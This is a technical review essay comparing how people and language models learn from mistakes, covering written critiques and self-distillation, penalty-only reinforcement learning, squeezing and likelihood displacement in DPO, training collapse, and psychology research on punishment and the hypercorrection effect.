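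Song and colleagues have two remedies. In the first, they train the model to give its revised answer straight after the question, without the critique. They score each revised answer against the average of the first attempts, rather than against the other revised answers. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 20 per cent of first attempts and 95 per cent of second attempts. In a group of eight, all the second attempts will be right about 66 per cent of the time. They would then all get the same score, so comparing them with each other would give no training signal, even though the model usually fails the puzzle at first. Comparing them with the average of the first attempts gives each right revision an advantage of 0.8.

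The second remedy, a form of critique training, also trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt, so even a failed attempt provides many tokens to learn from. Both methods did better than verdict-only GRPO on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

### Written feedback turned into a score for every token

Several methods from 2026 go further and use the feedback to judge an answer token by token. *MulFeRL* (2026) describes the best-known one, SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues introduced. The model writes an answer. A second copy of it, the "teacher", then reads the same answer with the feedback in its prompt. The teacher writes nothing. The developer only compares the probability of each token with and without the feedback:

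$$A_t = \log P(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the feedback, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Training makes a token more likely if its $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This is *self-distillation*, because the model learns to answer as it would if it had read the feedback.

Suppose the model divides where it should have multiplied. It gave the division sign a probability of 0.6, but with the feedback in the prompt that probability falls to 0.05, so $A_t$ is −2.48. For a correct number earlier in the solution, the probability rises from 0.70 to 0.75, so $A_t$ is 0.07. GRPO with a verdict would give both tokens the same penalty.

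Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used this method to compare kinds of feedback. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 282 mathematics problems in three ways: with verdicts (using GRPO), with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt, and with a critique of the model's own attempt in the teacher's prompt. A larger model wrote the critiques after reading both the attempt and the reference solution. These are the best scores each version reached on 30 other problems, with 12 attempts at each:

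| Feedback in training | Attempts that were right | Problems where the most common answer was right | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Critique of the attempt | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The reference solution was less effective because it differed from the model's attempt in wording and method as well as in correctness. In the cases that Kara and Ersoy plot, it lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in a fully correct attempt. The critique mainly lowered the probability of tokens around the mistake.

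The gap between verdicts and the other two is probably real, but this experiment exaggerates it. Kara and Ersoy chose problems that the model solved on fewer than 5 of 16 attempts, which is where verdicts are weakest. They also reported each score at its best point in training, which they chose using the same 30 test problems. By the end of training, the gap in average accuracy had narrowed to roughly 8 points. The teacher also ran in the model's longer "thinking" mode, so it may have passed on something besides the feedback. The evidence that critiques beat reference solutions is even weaker, since the difference in the last column is a single problem.

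### How to word a critique for a model

When the critique quoted the wrong step and explained what was wrong with it, as a teacher marking homework might well do, the teacher copy of the model mostly kept favouring that step, because the step was now in its prompt to be copied. The training signal therefore supported the mistake. This looks like the copying that made Gumaan's small agents repeat failed calls, but it is potentially worse here because it affects the weights.

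Leaving out the model's work also failed. When the critique only stated that a step was correct, the teacher drifted towards other ways of writing it, and the signal made sound reasoning less likely. Kara and Ersoy had the critic copy the correct steps word for word, replace the wrong one with the right step and continue from there, so copying favours only correct steps.

These critiques contain very little explanation. A short phrase names the error, and nearly everything else is a corrected version of the model's own solution. So the experiment mainly compares two kinds of correction, one written without regard to the model's attempt and one fitted to it. It gives developers a reason to fit corrections to the model's attempts, but it doesn't show that explaining an error adds any benefit.

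Self-distillation also depends on the model using the feedback in its prompt well, which Gumaan's small models mostly failed to do. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore trains the teacher as well as the student, so that the teacher gets better at turning a diagnosis into right answers. Other papers apply the method outside mathematics. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it on models that grade other models' answers, where knowing whether the final grade was right doesn't show which criteria to use. *AdviSD* (2026) uses feedback on selected decisions to train a model that advises a stronger one through long tasks.

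Even a verdict can serve as the feedback in the prompt. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes SD-Zero, in which one model writes an answer and then revises it knowing only whether it was right. Once a model knows its answer is wrong, it can sometimes find the mistake in its working, but the Luganda learners couldn't use verdicts this way.

### When the explanation may be unnecessary

Alazraki and colleagues tested explanations more directly than anyone else here, and found that models did better without them. They put eight solved problems in a model's prompt and then gave it a task. In one version, each problem came with a wrong solution, an explanation of the mistake and a right solution. A second version left out the explanation, and a third had only right solutions.

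One problem asks how many calories are in a box of 4 bags of cookies, with 20 cookies in each bag and 20 calories in each cookie. The wrong solution finds 400 calories in a bag, then divides by 4 instead of multiplying. The explanation points this out, but anyone who sees the right solution beside the wrong one can spot the difference, and apparently the models could too.

The version without explanations beat the version with them in 88 per cent of comparisons, and beat right solutions alone in 85 per cent. The comparisons covered seven models, four sets of mathematics problems, and tasks such as solving a new problem or repairing a wrong solution. Eight pairs of wrong and right solutions also usually did better than fourteen right solutions, which took up about as much space, so the wrong solutions weren't helping merely by making the prompt longer.

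The differences were often small. On new problems, leaving out the explanations raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Alazraki and colleagues also had people rate, from 0 to 2, 300 explanations that the models wrote when judging solutions. The average rating was 1.01 for models that had seen example explanations, 0.98 for those that had seen only the pairs, and 0.68 for those that had seen only right solutions. The models seem to have got nearly everything from the pairs that they got from the explanations.

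This doesn't contradict Kara and Ersoy, who updated a model's weights using critiques of its own attempt at the problem it was learning from. Alazraki and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put explanations of other models' mistakes on other problems in the prompt. They leave open whether the result would hold in fine-tuning. For now, it is a good reason to try the pairs alone before adding explanations to a prompt.

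It is tempting to connect this with Siegler's children, who also did well without anyone telling them the reason. But Siegler's children had to put the reason into words, whereas the models went straight to the task in the solving and repairing tests. The human finding that explanations help therefore has some support in models only if "explanation" includes showing exactly where an attempt went wrong. (Refutation texts, which state a common misconception and explain why it is false, belong with confident errors and come up in a later section.)

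### When the feedback should arrive

Feedback can still help people when it comes late, although a delay of minutes removed the benefit of guessing in the word-pair experiments of Hays and colleagues. In *The Pretesting Effect: Exploring the Impact of Feedback and Final Test Timing* (Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia, 2025), people tried to guess unknown information and saw the answer either immediately or after a delay, which was 24 hours in one experiment and 48 in the other. Immediate answers led to better recall, but even with the delay, guessing beat simply reading the material, so a test is still worth giving when the teacher can't mark it until the next day.

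Delaying feedback by hours has no equivalent in training. A model's weights don't change during the delay unless someone trains it, and fine-tuning on a correction doesn't depend on the earlier attempt.

In reinforcement learning, the comparable delay is the number of updates between an attempt and the use of its score. Developers often generate a large batch of attempts and update the weights several times while working through it. Suppose the model answered "Sydney" when that answer had a probability of 0.665, and other updates have since lowered it to 0.05. Penalizing "Sydney" would now target a mistake the model has almost stopped making, and the attempt no longer represents the model's current errors. Developers can address this problem, which is unrelated to memory, by using attempts soon after the model writes them.

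## What punishment and penalties do to a wrong answer

Animal trainers use punishment, and language model developers use penalties, to make a wrong response rarer. Neither supplies the right response, so the result depends heavily on what the learner does instead. Psychologists reached that conclusion through decades of experiments, and for a language model much of it follows from how the training update is calculated.

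### Thorndike and Estes

Edward Thorndike's original law of effect, from 1911, held that satisfaction strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and that discomfort weakens it. By 1932, in *The Fundamentals of Learning*, he had dropped the claim about discomfort. In one of his experiments, people guessed which of five English words translated a Spanish one, and heard "right" or "wrong" after each guess. Hearing "right" made them much more likely to repeat the guess, but "wrong" did little to stop them repeating it. Thorndike concluded that punishment doesn't weaken a habit directly, and that if it helps, it does so by getting the learner to try something else, which may then bring a reward.

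Just giving an answer can make it come to mind more easily, as it seems to for people with amnesia. So "wrong" may have weakened guesses that would otherwise have become more frequent. The word is also barely a punishment, since it only tells people that their answer was incorrect. Telling people only whether they were right did almost nothing for those learning Luganda either.

In *An Experimental Study of Punishment* (1944), William Estes trained rats to press a lever for food, then stopped the food. During the first part of the period without food, he shocked some of the rats for pressing. These rats pressed much less, but they started again once the shocks ended. After mild shocks, they pressed about as many times before giving up as rats that had never been shocked. Shocks given at times unrelated to pressing reduced it about as much, so Estes thought that shocks mostly caused a general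 fear that interrupted whatever the rat was doing.

The rat's fear fades when the shocks stop, but the changes a penalty makes to a model's weights last until further training alters them.

### When punishment works

Nathan Azrin and William Holz reviewed the later experiments, including many of their own with pigeons, in their 1966 chapter *Punishment*. They found that a severe enough shock could stop a response permanently, so Estes's conclusion applies mainly to mild punishment. Punishment worked best when it was strong from the start and immediately followed every instance of the response. A strong shock stopped pigeons from pecking if it was introduced suddenly, but they kept pecking at the same strength if the shocks had increased in small steps.

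Azrin and Holz also found that punishment worked far better when the animal had an alternative. A hungry pigeon kept pecking through a good deal of shock if that was its only way to get food. If a second response earned the same food without a shock, even mild punishment could end the first one. This fits Thorndike's later view, and of the animal findings it has the clearest parallel in language models.

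Punishment can also help people learn a movement faster. In *The dissociable effects of punishment and reward on motor learning* (2015), Galea and colleagues had people reach for targets with a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. Some lost money according to how far they missed, and others earned money according to how close they came. Those who lost money corrected their aim faster, while those who earned it kept more of what they had learned once the cursor disappeared. Everyone could see where the cursor went during training, so the experiment shows that punishment can speed up learning from a correction, but not that it can replace the correction.

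### Knowing what the punishment was for

People sometimes repeat a punished action because they haven't learned that it causes the punishment. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, studied this with a computer game in which players clicked on two planets to earn points. Clicking on one of the planets also led to pirate attacks that took points away. Players who kept clicking on that planet hadn't learned that their clicks led to the attacks.

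A follow-up, *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, pooled three experiments with 404 players. Only 104 of them learned from experience alone to avoid the planet that led to attacks. Another 191 avoided it once the experimenters told them which planet it was, and the remaining 109 kept choosing it even then. The three groups had clicked at about the same rate before the attacks began, so the difference wasn't due to effort. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* reports a similar failure in rats. Neither weaker fear nor a stronger appetite for reward could explain it.

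A language model does not have to work out which answer a penalty is for, because the update applies directly to the text that earned it. But within that answer, the basic scheme penalises sound steps along with the faulty one. Yang and colleagues observed that long wrong solutions contain self-checks and corrections more often than right ones, partly because they are longer. A uniform penalty could therefore discourage self-checking and correction, which the developer wants to keep.

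### The arithmetic of a penalty

Supervised fine-tuning raises the logarithm of the target's probability, and a penalty lowers the same quantity for a bad answer. For an answer of one token, the penalty update is therefore the supervised one with its signs reversed:

$$\Delta z_k \propto \begin{cases} -(1 - p_k) & \text{if } k \text{ is the penalised answer} \\ p_k & \text{for every other answer} \end{cases}$$

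The penalised answer's logit falls by 1 minus its probability, and every other answer's logit rises by that answer's probability. These changes do not depend on which of the other answers is right.

Here are two questions, each with three possible answers and a penalty of step size 1:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First question:* wrong (penalised) | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.21 |
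| Right | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.39 |
| Other | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.39 |
| *Second question:* wrong (penalised) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |
| Favourite, also wrong | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.956 |
| Right | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.043 |

On the first question, the penalty raises the probabilities of the right answer and the other wrong answer equally. That is still progress, because the model will soon give the other wrong answer and be penalized for it too. After that second penalty, the right answer has a probability of about 0.55, which the model has reached by elimination, as a pupil can on a multiple-choice question.

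On the second question, the right answer's logit rises but its probability falls by half. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, so an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise. That average is about 0.81 here, because the model's favourite answer has most of the probability. The penalty has removed an error the model hardly ever made, but it has also made the error it nearly always makes more likely.

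A model that trains on its own errors will produce the 0.01 answer only about once in a hundred attempts, so the second situation seldom arises on a short question. It can arise often when the errors come from another model or a person. Long solutions are also a risk, because some of their thousands of sampled tokens will be unlikely.

The push from a correction also shrinks as the right answer becomes likely, whereas the push from a penalty grows towards 1 as the bad answer becomes unlikely. Both equal $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer being corrected towards or penalised. The penalty's push on the logit never exceeds 1. *RIFT* (2026) describes a gradient that grows without limit as the bad answer's probability approaches zero, but that is the gradient with respect to the probability itself, which softmax multiplies by $p(1-p)$ to give the push on the logit. The problem is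 that the push doesn't fade when a developer keeps penalising the same stored answer. Sampling solves this for a model's own errors, since a model that has stopped giving an answer gets no more penalties for it. DPO also limits the problem, because its push weakens as the gap between the two answers widens.

### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of penalties alone. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem. One copy learned only from its right attempts and another only from its wrong ones. A weighted version used both but gave rewards a tenth of their usual weight. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved on one try and within 256 tries.

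| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

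On MATH, penalizing wrong answers without training on any right ones raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, and left Pass@256 unchanged. Rewarding right answers alone gave a similar Pass@1 but lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points, and it already scored below the untrained model at four tries (81.6 against 83.7). Rewards alone had the best Pass@1 on the two competition sets, AIME and AMC. The Pass@256 differences on those sets are small in absolute terms. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, penalties alone and GRPO differ by one problem.

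Most of the difference between rewards and penalties comes from how they change the logits, the scores a model converts into token probabilities. A reward makes the sampled answer more likely and everything else less likely, including other right answers, while a penalty leaves the alternatives available. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, stayed close to the untrained model's level with penalties only and dropped fast with rewards only.

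The arithmetic also explains why penalising whole solutions didn't ruin the model's English. A token with a probability of 0.99, such as the second half of a common phrase, gets a push of only 0.01.

GRPO uses penalties too, but they don't spread probability to answers the model hasn't tried. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, show why. If $A_k$ is the total advantage of the attempts that gave answer $k$, then

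$$\Delta z_k \propto A_k - p_k \sum_j A_j$$

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group. For instance, two right attempts at 1.73 and six wrong ones at −0.58 cancel out. The second term then disappears, and the update doesn't directly change the logit of an unsampled answer. When penalties outweigh rewards, the sum is negative and every unsampled answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability.

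### What the model must already know

Elimination works only if the right answer is among the answers the model might give. Zhu and colleagues' second model, Qwen3-4B, is an extreme case. Its developers had already trained it to reason at length in a "thinking" mode, in which it solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH problems on one try. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off, so the penalties only had to make it use an ability it already had. Penalties alone raised its score to 94.0 per cent and GRPO raised it to 93.9, while rewards alone brought no improvement.

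Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison on tasks that models find unfamiliar. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Model and test | Before training | Penalties only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
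| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On the puzzles, neither model learned anything from penalties alone. A model that almost never solves a puzzle has a huge number of wrong answers to rule out, and each penalty mostly makes another wrong answer more likely. A single success is much more useful, because rewarding it directly makes the correct answer more likely. Still, training on both penalties and rewards did much better than training on rewards alone.

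Wu and colleagues conclude that penalty-only training needs a good match between model and task, which they measure by Pass@k. Their figures suggest that the match needn't be very good. They class Llama as poorly matched to mathematics, yet penalties did slightly better than rewards when it was trained on that subject. It seems to be enough for a model to solve a third of the problems at the start, but one in a hundred is too few.

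Training on penalties alone can fail even when the material is familiar to the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models this way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, but less than when it was trained on both rewards and penalties. A model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1 got worse. The third, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. When Tang and colleagues varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got the best results by giving rewards half the weight of penalties, compared with the one-tenth weight that Zhu and colleagues used.

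Azrin and Holz found that pigeons easily give up a punished response when they have another way to get food. Similarly, penalizing a language model's wrong answer is useful when the model already assigns a fair probability to the right one, though the mechanism is different.

### The squeezing effect

The second question in the table of examples shows the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) named in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Penalising an unlikely answer moves probability from nearly every other answer to the one that was already most likely. This happens in any model that ends in a softmax, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a simple classifier unrelated to language.

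Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in small language models during DPO, using preferred and rejected answers that the models hadn't written. For 500 prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many possible answers, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected ones. All of these log-probabilities fell, even those of the preferred answers. The average log-probability of the text made by choosing the most probable token at every position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. That text isn't necessarily a good answer. They suggest that this rise is why models sometimes start repeating phrases after such training.

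Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO, because a bad answer is safer to penalize once it has become fairly likely. Before DPO, ChatGPT and Claude both slightly preferred answers from the model without the extra fine-tuning. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred answers from the model with it 69 per cent of the time, and Claude 60 per cent. *Gradient-Gated DPO* addresses the problem more directly, by shrinking the penalty when the bad answer is already very unlikely.

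Squeezing gives developers another reason to use a model's own errors, which are usually more likely under that model than errors from elsewhere. Using them doesn't eliminate squeezing, though. *SPS* (2026) describes it during GRPO, where the model generates every attempt itself. Tang and colleagues found that penalising the most likely fifth of tokens five times as hard raised entropy, while doing the same to the least likely fifth lowered it.

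### Likelihood displacement

A preferred answer can become less likely during DPO even when squeezing can't be the cause. If both answers are single tokens, the reward raises the preferred logit by $1-p$ and lowers every other logit by $p$, while the penalty does the reverse for the rejected answer. Most of these changes cancel, leaving the preferred logit up by 1, the rejected one down by 1 and the rest unchanged, so the preferred answer should always become more likely.

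Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO often fails to make the preferred answer more likely. They trained three models to agree or disagree with a statement in one word, using DPO on a single prompt at a time. When they trained a model with 1 billion weights to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They call this fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It can be harmless, as when "yes" replaces "Yes", but here the model moved to the opposite answer.

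This happens because tokens don't have independent logits. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and each token as another list. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products to get the token's logit. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the text's list towards the list for "No" and away from the list for "Never".

In a simplified example, each token's list has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for plainness. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The shift is "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). It leaves the logit of "No" unchanged (−1 + 1 = 0), lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the training required, but "Yes" has gained the most. The two negative words are so similar that subtracting one from the other removes most of the disagreement.

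Displacement can defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers the model represented most similarly prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to keep the preferred answers likely.

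This complicates the advice to train on near misses. A model can learn more from a rejected answer that is close to the right one, but if its internal representations of the two are almost identical, penalizing the rejected answer also makes the right one less likely. Razin and colleagues found that overlap in wording didn't identify the harmful pairs, so a developer can't find them by reading the answers.

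The same problem occurs within long answers. *ResRL* (2026) points out that a penalty on a wrong solution also lowers the probability of valid tokens that right solutions share, and it limits the penalty to the part of the wrong solution's representation that right solutions don't share. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability falls very steeply. If so, a developer may be able to fix much of it without weakening the penalty everywhere.

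### Signs that training is becoming unstable

The average reward, which developers usually watch, can keep rising while penalties damage the model. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked small Qwen models that learned by GRPO to answer questions with a search engine. At first, the probability that the models assigned to correct responses stayed flat while the reward rose, although training should have been raising both. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability declined slowly while the reward still rose. Then the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. Entropy surged before the collapse, and the models began to write nonsense. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so neither was a warning sign.

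Many of the penalties had discouraged good actions. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful attempt, and the penalty for the wrong final answer lowered the probability of that search too. As the model's responses became less probable, the penalties did more damage, which lowered their probability further. Deng and colleagues added a term that counteracts any fall in a response's probability and applies only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and raised average scores over ordinary GRPO by 45 per cent for the smaller model and 37 per cent for the larger one.

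Penalties can push entropy too low or too high. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a collapse to low entropy, in which penalties keep raising the probability of the dominant answer until the model stops trying others. *R³L* (2026) describes the opposite, which happens when most attempts fail. Penalties then lower the probability of likely tokens, and without a strong reward to shift that probability to a right answer, it spreads across the vocabulary. The garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base looks like this second problem. Developers should therefore be wary of a steep rise or fall in entropy, and shouldn't take high entropy as proof of healthy exploration. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, penalties also kept entropy up on the logic puzzles, where the models learned nothing.

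Yu and colleagues gave penalties much more weight than rewards by cutting the weight of rewards to a tenth, much as Zhu and colleagues had, and got better Pass@k than GRPO on all three of their tests. But they warn that such training can collapse in its later stages, when wrong answers that the model is too sure of displace right ones. Zhu and colleagues saw no decline with their weighted version, though performance fell when they trained on penalties alone for hundreds of steps. They suggest using penalties alone only as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues similarly put extra weight on penalties for likely tokens and on rewards for unlikely ones early in training, then gradually remove it.

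## How strongly to correct a confident error

Once people have seen the right answer, they usually correct mistakes they were sure of more readily than guesses. This pattern, called the hypercorrection effect, is the opposite of what common sense suggests. Developers can choose how strongly training corrects each of a model's errors, so they need to know whether its confident errors are also easy to correct or need a stronger correction.

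### The effect in people

Interference theory, which wrongly predicted that guessing at related word pairs would do harm, also predicts that a confident error will keep coming to mind and get in the way of the right answer, because people tend to be most confident in the answers that come to mind most easily.

*Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence* (Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber, 2013) mentions early evidence against this view. In 1976, Kulhavy, Yekovich and Dyer found that people spent longer on the feedback after confident errors than after hesitant ones. *Beyond Hypercorrection* (Griffiths and Higham) quotes the group's reason for expecting little from feedback on hesitant errors, which is that people mostly answer hesitantly because they haven't understood the material or the question, and the right answer alone won't fix that.

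In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe ran the experiment that gave the effect its name. People answered general-knowledge questions, such as what poison Socrates took, and rated their confidence in each answer until they had given 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. They saw the right answer immediately after each mistake. After a five-minute break, they wrote down three possible answers to each question and starred the one they believed.

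Asking people for three answers showed that the old mistake still came to mind, and more often when they had been sure of it, as interference theory predicts. But they rarely starred it, and they starred the right answer more often for their confident errors than for their hesitant ones.

Sitzman and colleagues report an average gamma correlation of 0.36 for the effect. This means that when a person made two errors with different confidence ratings and later corrected only one, it was the more confident error 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

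*The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) includes results from the authors' 2001 poster, in which people corrected 61 per cent of low-confidence errors, 81 per cent of medium-confidence errors and 87 per cent of high-confidence errors. These averages come from only 23 people, and the difference has usually been smaller since. In the 2006 paper's own two experiments, people corrected 73 and 67 per cent of low-confidence errors and 82 and 77 per cent of high-confidence errors, with gammas of 0.13 and 0.16. So high-confidence errors are somewhat easier to correct, but people correct most errors of both kinds.

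The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018), college students in an introductory horticulture class answered questions about the course, rated their confidence, saw the right answers and took a later test. They corrected their confident errors more often. Students who already knew more about the subject tended to be more confident and to correct their errors more effectively, which complicates the explanation. (Some confident errors come back after a week, according to *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*.)

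### Surprise and attention

Butterfield and Metcalfe favour surprise as the explanation. Someone who is sure of an answer doesn't expect to hear that it is wrong, and people remember surprising events better, presumably because they pay more attention to them.

Butterfield and Mangels found some support for this in 2003 by recording electrical activity from the scalp. About 350 milliseconds after people learned whether they were right, a positive wave peaked near the front of the head. It was larger after confident errors than after hesitant ones, and larger for errors that people later corrected. The wave resembles the P3a, which the brain produces in response to rare or novel events.

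Butterfield and Metcalfe then tried to measure attention more directly. Students answered general-knowledge questions and pressed the space bar whenever they heard a faint tone. Some tones came within half a second of the right answer appearing on the screen. If the answer absorbed a student's attention, the student should miss the tone.

Students missed more tones while reading the answers to their confident errors, with a gamma of −0.22 between confidence and hearing the tone. They were also more likely to correct an error if they had missed the tone (−0.31). But in this experiment a tone came with every confident error and only a quarter of the hesitant ones, so students might have been responding to the pattern of tones. In a second experiment, a tone came with 75 per cent of answers of every kind, and the results were almost the same (−0.21 and −0.30).

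Students also missed more tones when a hesitant answer turned out to be right than when a confident one did, so the effect didn't depend on the answer being wrong. Fazio and Marsh similarly found in 2009 that people were more likely to remember the colour of the feedback's text, or whether a man or a woman had read it out, when the feedback contradicted their expectations.

This is good evidence that unexpected feedback gets more attention. It is weaker evidence that attention causes the hypercorrection effect, because someone who knows a subject well may find its answers both more interesting and easier to learn.

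If surprise matters because people notice a clash with their earlier confidence, the hypercorrection effect should shrink as they forget how confident they were. Sitzman and colleagues tested this by delaying the right answers by 25 minutes. People recalled their confidence in their errors less accurately after the delay. Excluding ratings of zero, their recalled ratings were within 10 points of the originals on a 100-point scale 56 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent when they saw the answer at once. The hypercorrection effect hardly changed, with gammas of 0.19 and 0.21. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) likewise found that a delay didn't reduce it. These results make remembered confidence an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out surprise, because people might be surprised afresh when they see an unexpected answer.

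### Knowing more to begin with

The other main explanation is that people make confident errors on subjects they know something about. Someone who knows a fair amount of European geography may say with confidence that Glasgow is the capital of Scotland. They have probably heard of Edinburgh too, so they only need to learn that it is the capital. Someone who has no idea what the capital is may have to learn the name as well.

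In *People's hypercorrection of high-confidence errors* (2011), Metcalfe and Finn found that people were closer to the right answer when they had been confident in a wrong one. People claimed more often that they had "known it all along" when they saw the answers to their confident errors. That could have been hindsight, so in later experiments Metcalfe and Finn told people they were wrong and let them try again before seeing the answer. After a confident error, people were more likely to produce the right answer on the second try than after a less confident one. They were also more likely to pick it from a list, and they needed fewer of its letters as hints.

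Sitzman and colleagues compared the two explanations in one experiment. After seeing each answer, 32 students rated from 1 to 7 how well they had already known it. This rating predicted which errors they corrected far better than their confidence in the error did (gammas of 0.71 and 0.27). When the same statistical model included both measures, confidence added little if students had seen the answer after a delay, and nothing reliable if they had seen it immediately.

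Students corrected at least 80 per cent of their errors on easy questions but only about 25 per cent on hard ones, although their average confidence in those errors was similar (between 13 and 16 out of 100). Because students were rarely sure of their errors, the experiment was a weak test of whether confidence predicts correction. Students also rated their prior knowledge after seeing the answer, so they may have mistaken an answer that seemed easy to remember for one they had already known.

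When Butterfield and Metcalfe controlled for the difficulty of each question, the correlation between confidence and correction fell to 0.11 but remained statistically significant. They also compared people who got the same question wrong, and those who had been more confident were still more likely to correct their error. That comparison removes differences between questions, but not differences in what each person knew.

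Neither surprise nor prior knowledge easily explains all the results of an experiment in *Memory and truth*. When people had made an error and then received a false correction, they were more likely to learn the false answer if they had been confident in their error (a gamma of 0.40). They couldn't have partly known the answer already, because it was false, though familiarity with a subject may make any answer easier to learn. When people had answered correctly and then received a false correction, confidence made no reliable difference (a gamma of 0.09), even though feedback that contradicts a confident right answer should be at least as surprising. The experiment was too small to show that the two conditions differed. Surprise and prior knowledge probably both contribute, and the evidence for prior knowledge is stronger.

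### Remembering the mistake

People might also correct a confident error because they remember making it. On this view, which psychologists call recursive reminding, seeing the right answer reminds learners of their wrong one, and they store both in one memory. When the question comes up again, remembering the mistake brings back the correction.

Iwaki, Takahashi and Kaneko (2024), in *How does error correction occur during lexical learning?*, studied hypercorrection using the pronunciation of Japanese idioms. Five minutes after the first test, people tried to recall both their original error and the right answer. The usual hypercorrection effect appeared overall, but not among errors that people had forgotten. This suggests that extra attention to the right answer isn't enough to explain the effect, because it should have helped whether or not people remembered their error. People also remembered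 more when they had been shown their own error as well as the right answer.

Butterfield and Metcalfe's older data seem to conflict with Iwaki and colleagues' results, because they show hypercorrection even when people left the original error out of their three answers at the second test. But people can remember an error and still leave it out because they know it is wrong. Iwaki and colleagues tested memory better by asking people for the error itself.

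Griffiths and Higham found another case in which memory for the mistake seemed to matter more than confidence. They asked 20 students ordinary questions and trick questions such as "If beer is produced in a brewery, what is produced in a ginnery?" (The answer is cotton.) The students corrected confident errors more often than hesitant ones on ordinary questions, but just as often on trick questions. A student who suspects a trick but can't find it may think hard, choose "gin" without much confidence, and then remember that answer well because of the effort.

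Only seven students had made errors of every kind needed for the main comparison, so Griffiths and Higham ran a second experiment with 39. The questions most likely to make people suspicious also took the longest to answer. Across the experiments, memory for the feedback and for the original answer predicted correction, while confidence and surprise did not. A teacher therefore shouldn't dismiss an error made with low confidence, particularly if the pupil has thought about the question.

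Age differences are consistent with memory playing a role. Butterfield and Metcalfe mention work, unpublished at the time, in which older adults showed a weaker hypercorrection effect than young adults and repeated their confident errors more often. Memory for particular events tends to decline with age, so older people may be less able to remember that an answer was wrong.

### Refutation texts

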